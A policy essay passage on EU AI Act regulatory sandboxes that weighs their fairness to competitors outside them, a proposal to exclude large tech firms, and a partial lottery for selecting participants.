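EU sandboxes give participants advantages without exempting them from the rules. If two competitors use the same flawed triage test and break the same requirement of the Act, the protection from fines can cover only the one in the sandbox. That company has also had months of advice, often for free.

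Defenders of sandboxes usually argue that the law can treat companies differently for a good reason. A participant accepts supervision and gives the authority knowledge it couldn't get otherwise. Small companies have priority because they find it harder to pay for legal advice. Article 58 requires the selection criteria to be transparent and fair, and the Commission's draft gave rejected applicants a right of appeal.

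This defence is convincing only if other companies benefit from what the authority learns. If the authority tells everyone that the triage test was flawed, the competitor can fix its own test before anyone gets fined.

Ruschemeier would go further, banning major technology companies from sandboxes and restricting other well-resourced firms. A ban would free places for start-ups and keep the largest companies from gaining influence over the authority. But it would be hard to reconcile with Article 58, which opens sandboxes to any provider that meets the criteria. Checking whether an evaluation method works on the products that most people use would also be harder. A better compromise would be to charge large companies the full cost of supervision and reserve some places for small ones.

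A partial lottery would address the charge of arbitrary selection more directly. Suppose 30 of Spain's 44 applicants had met a reasonable standard. The authority could have filled its 12 places by drawing lots among those 30, holding separate draws for different sectors to keep the group varied and giving small companies better odds. Officials would have had less room to favour a company they liked. Researchers could also have compared the companies that won places with those that lost the draw, and that comparison would be much better evidence of a sandbox's effects than the existing studies of the FCA's scheme.
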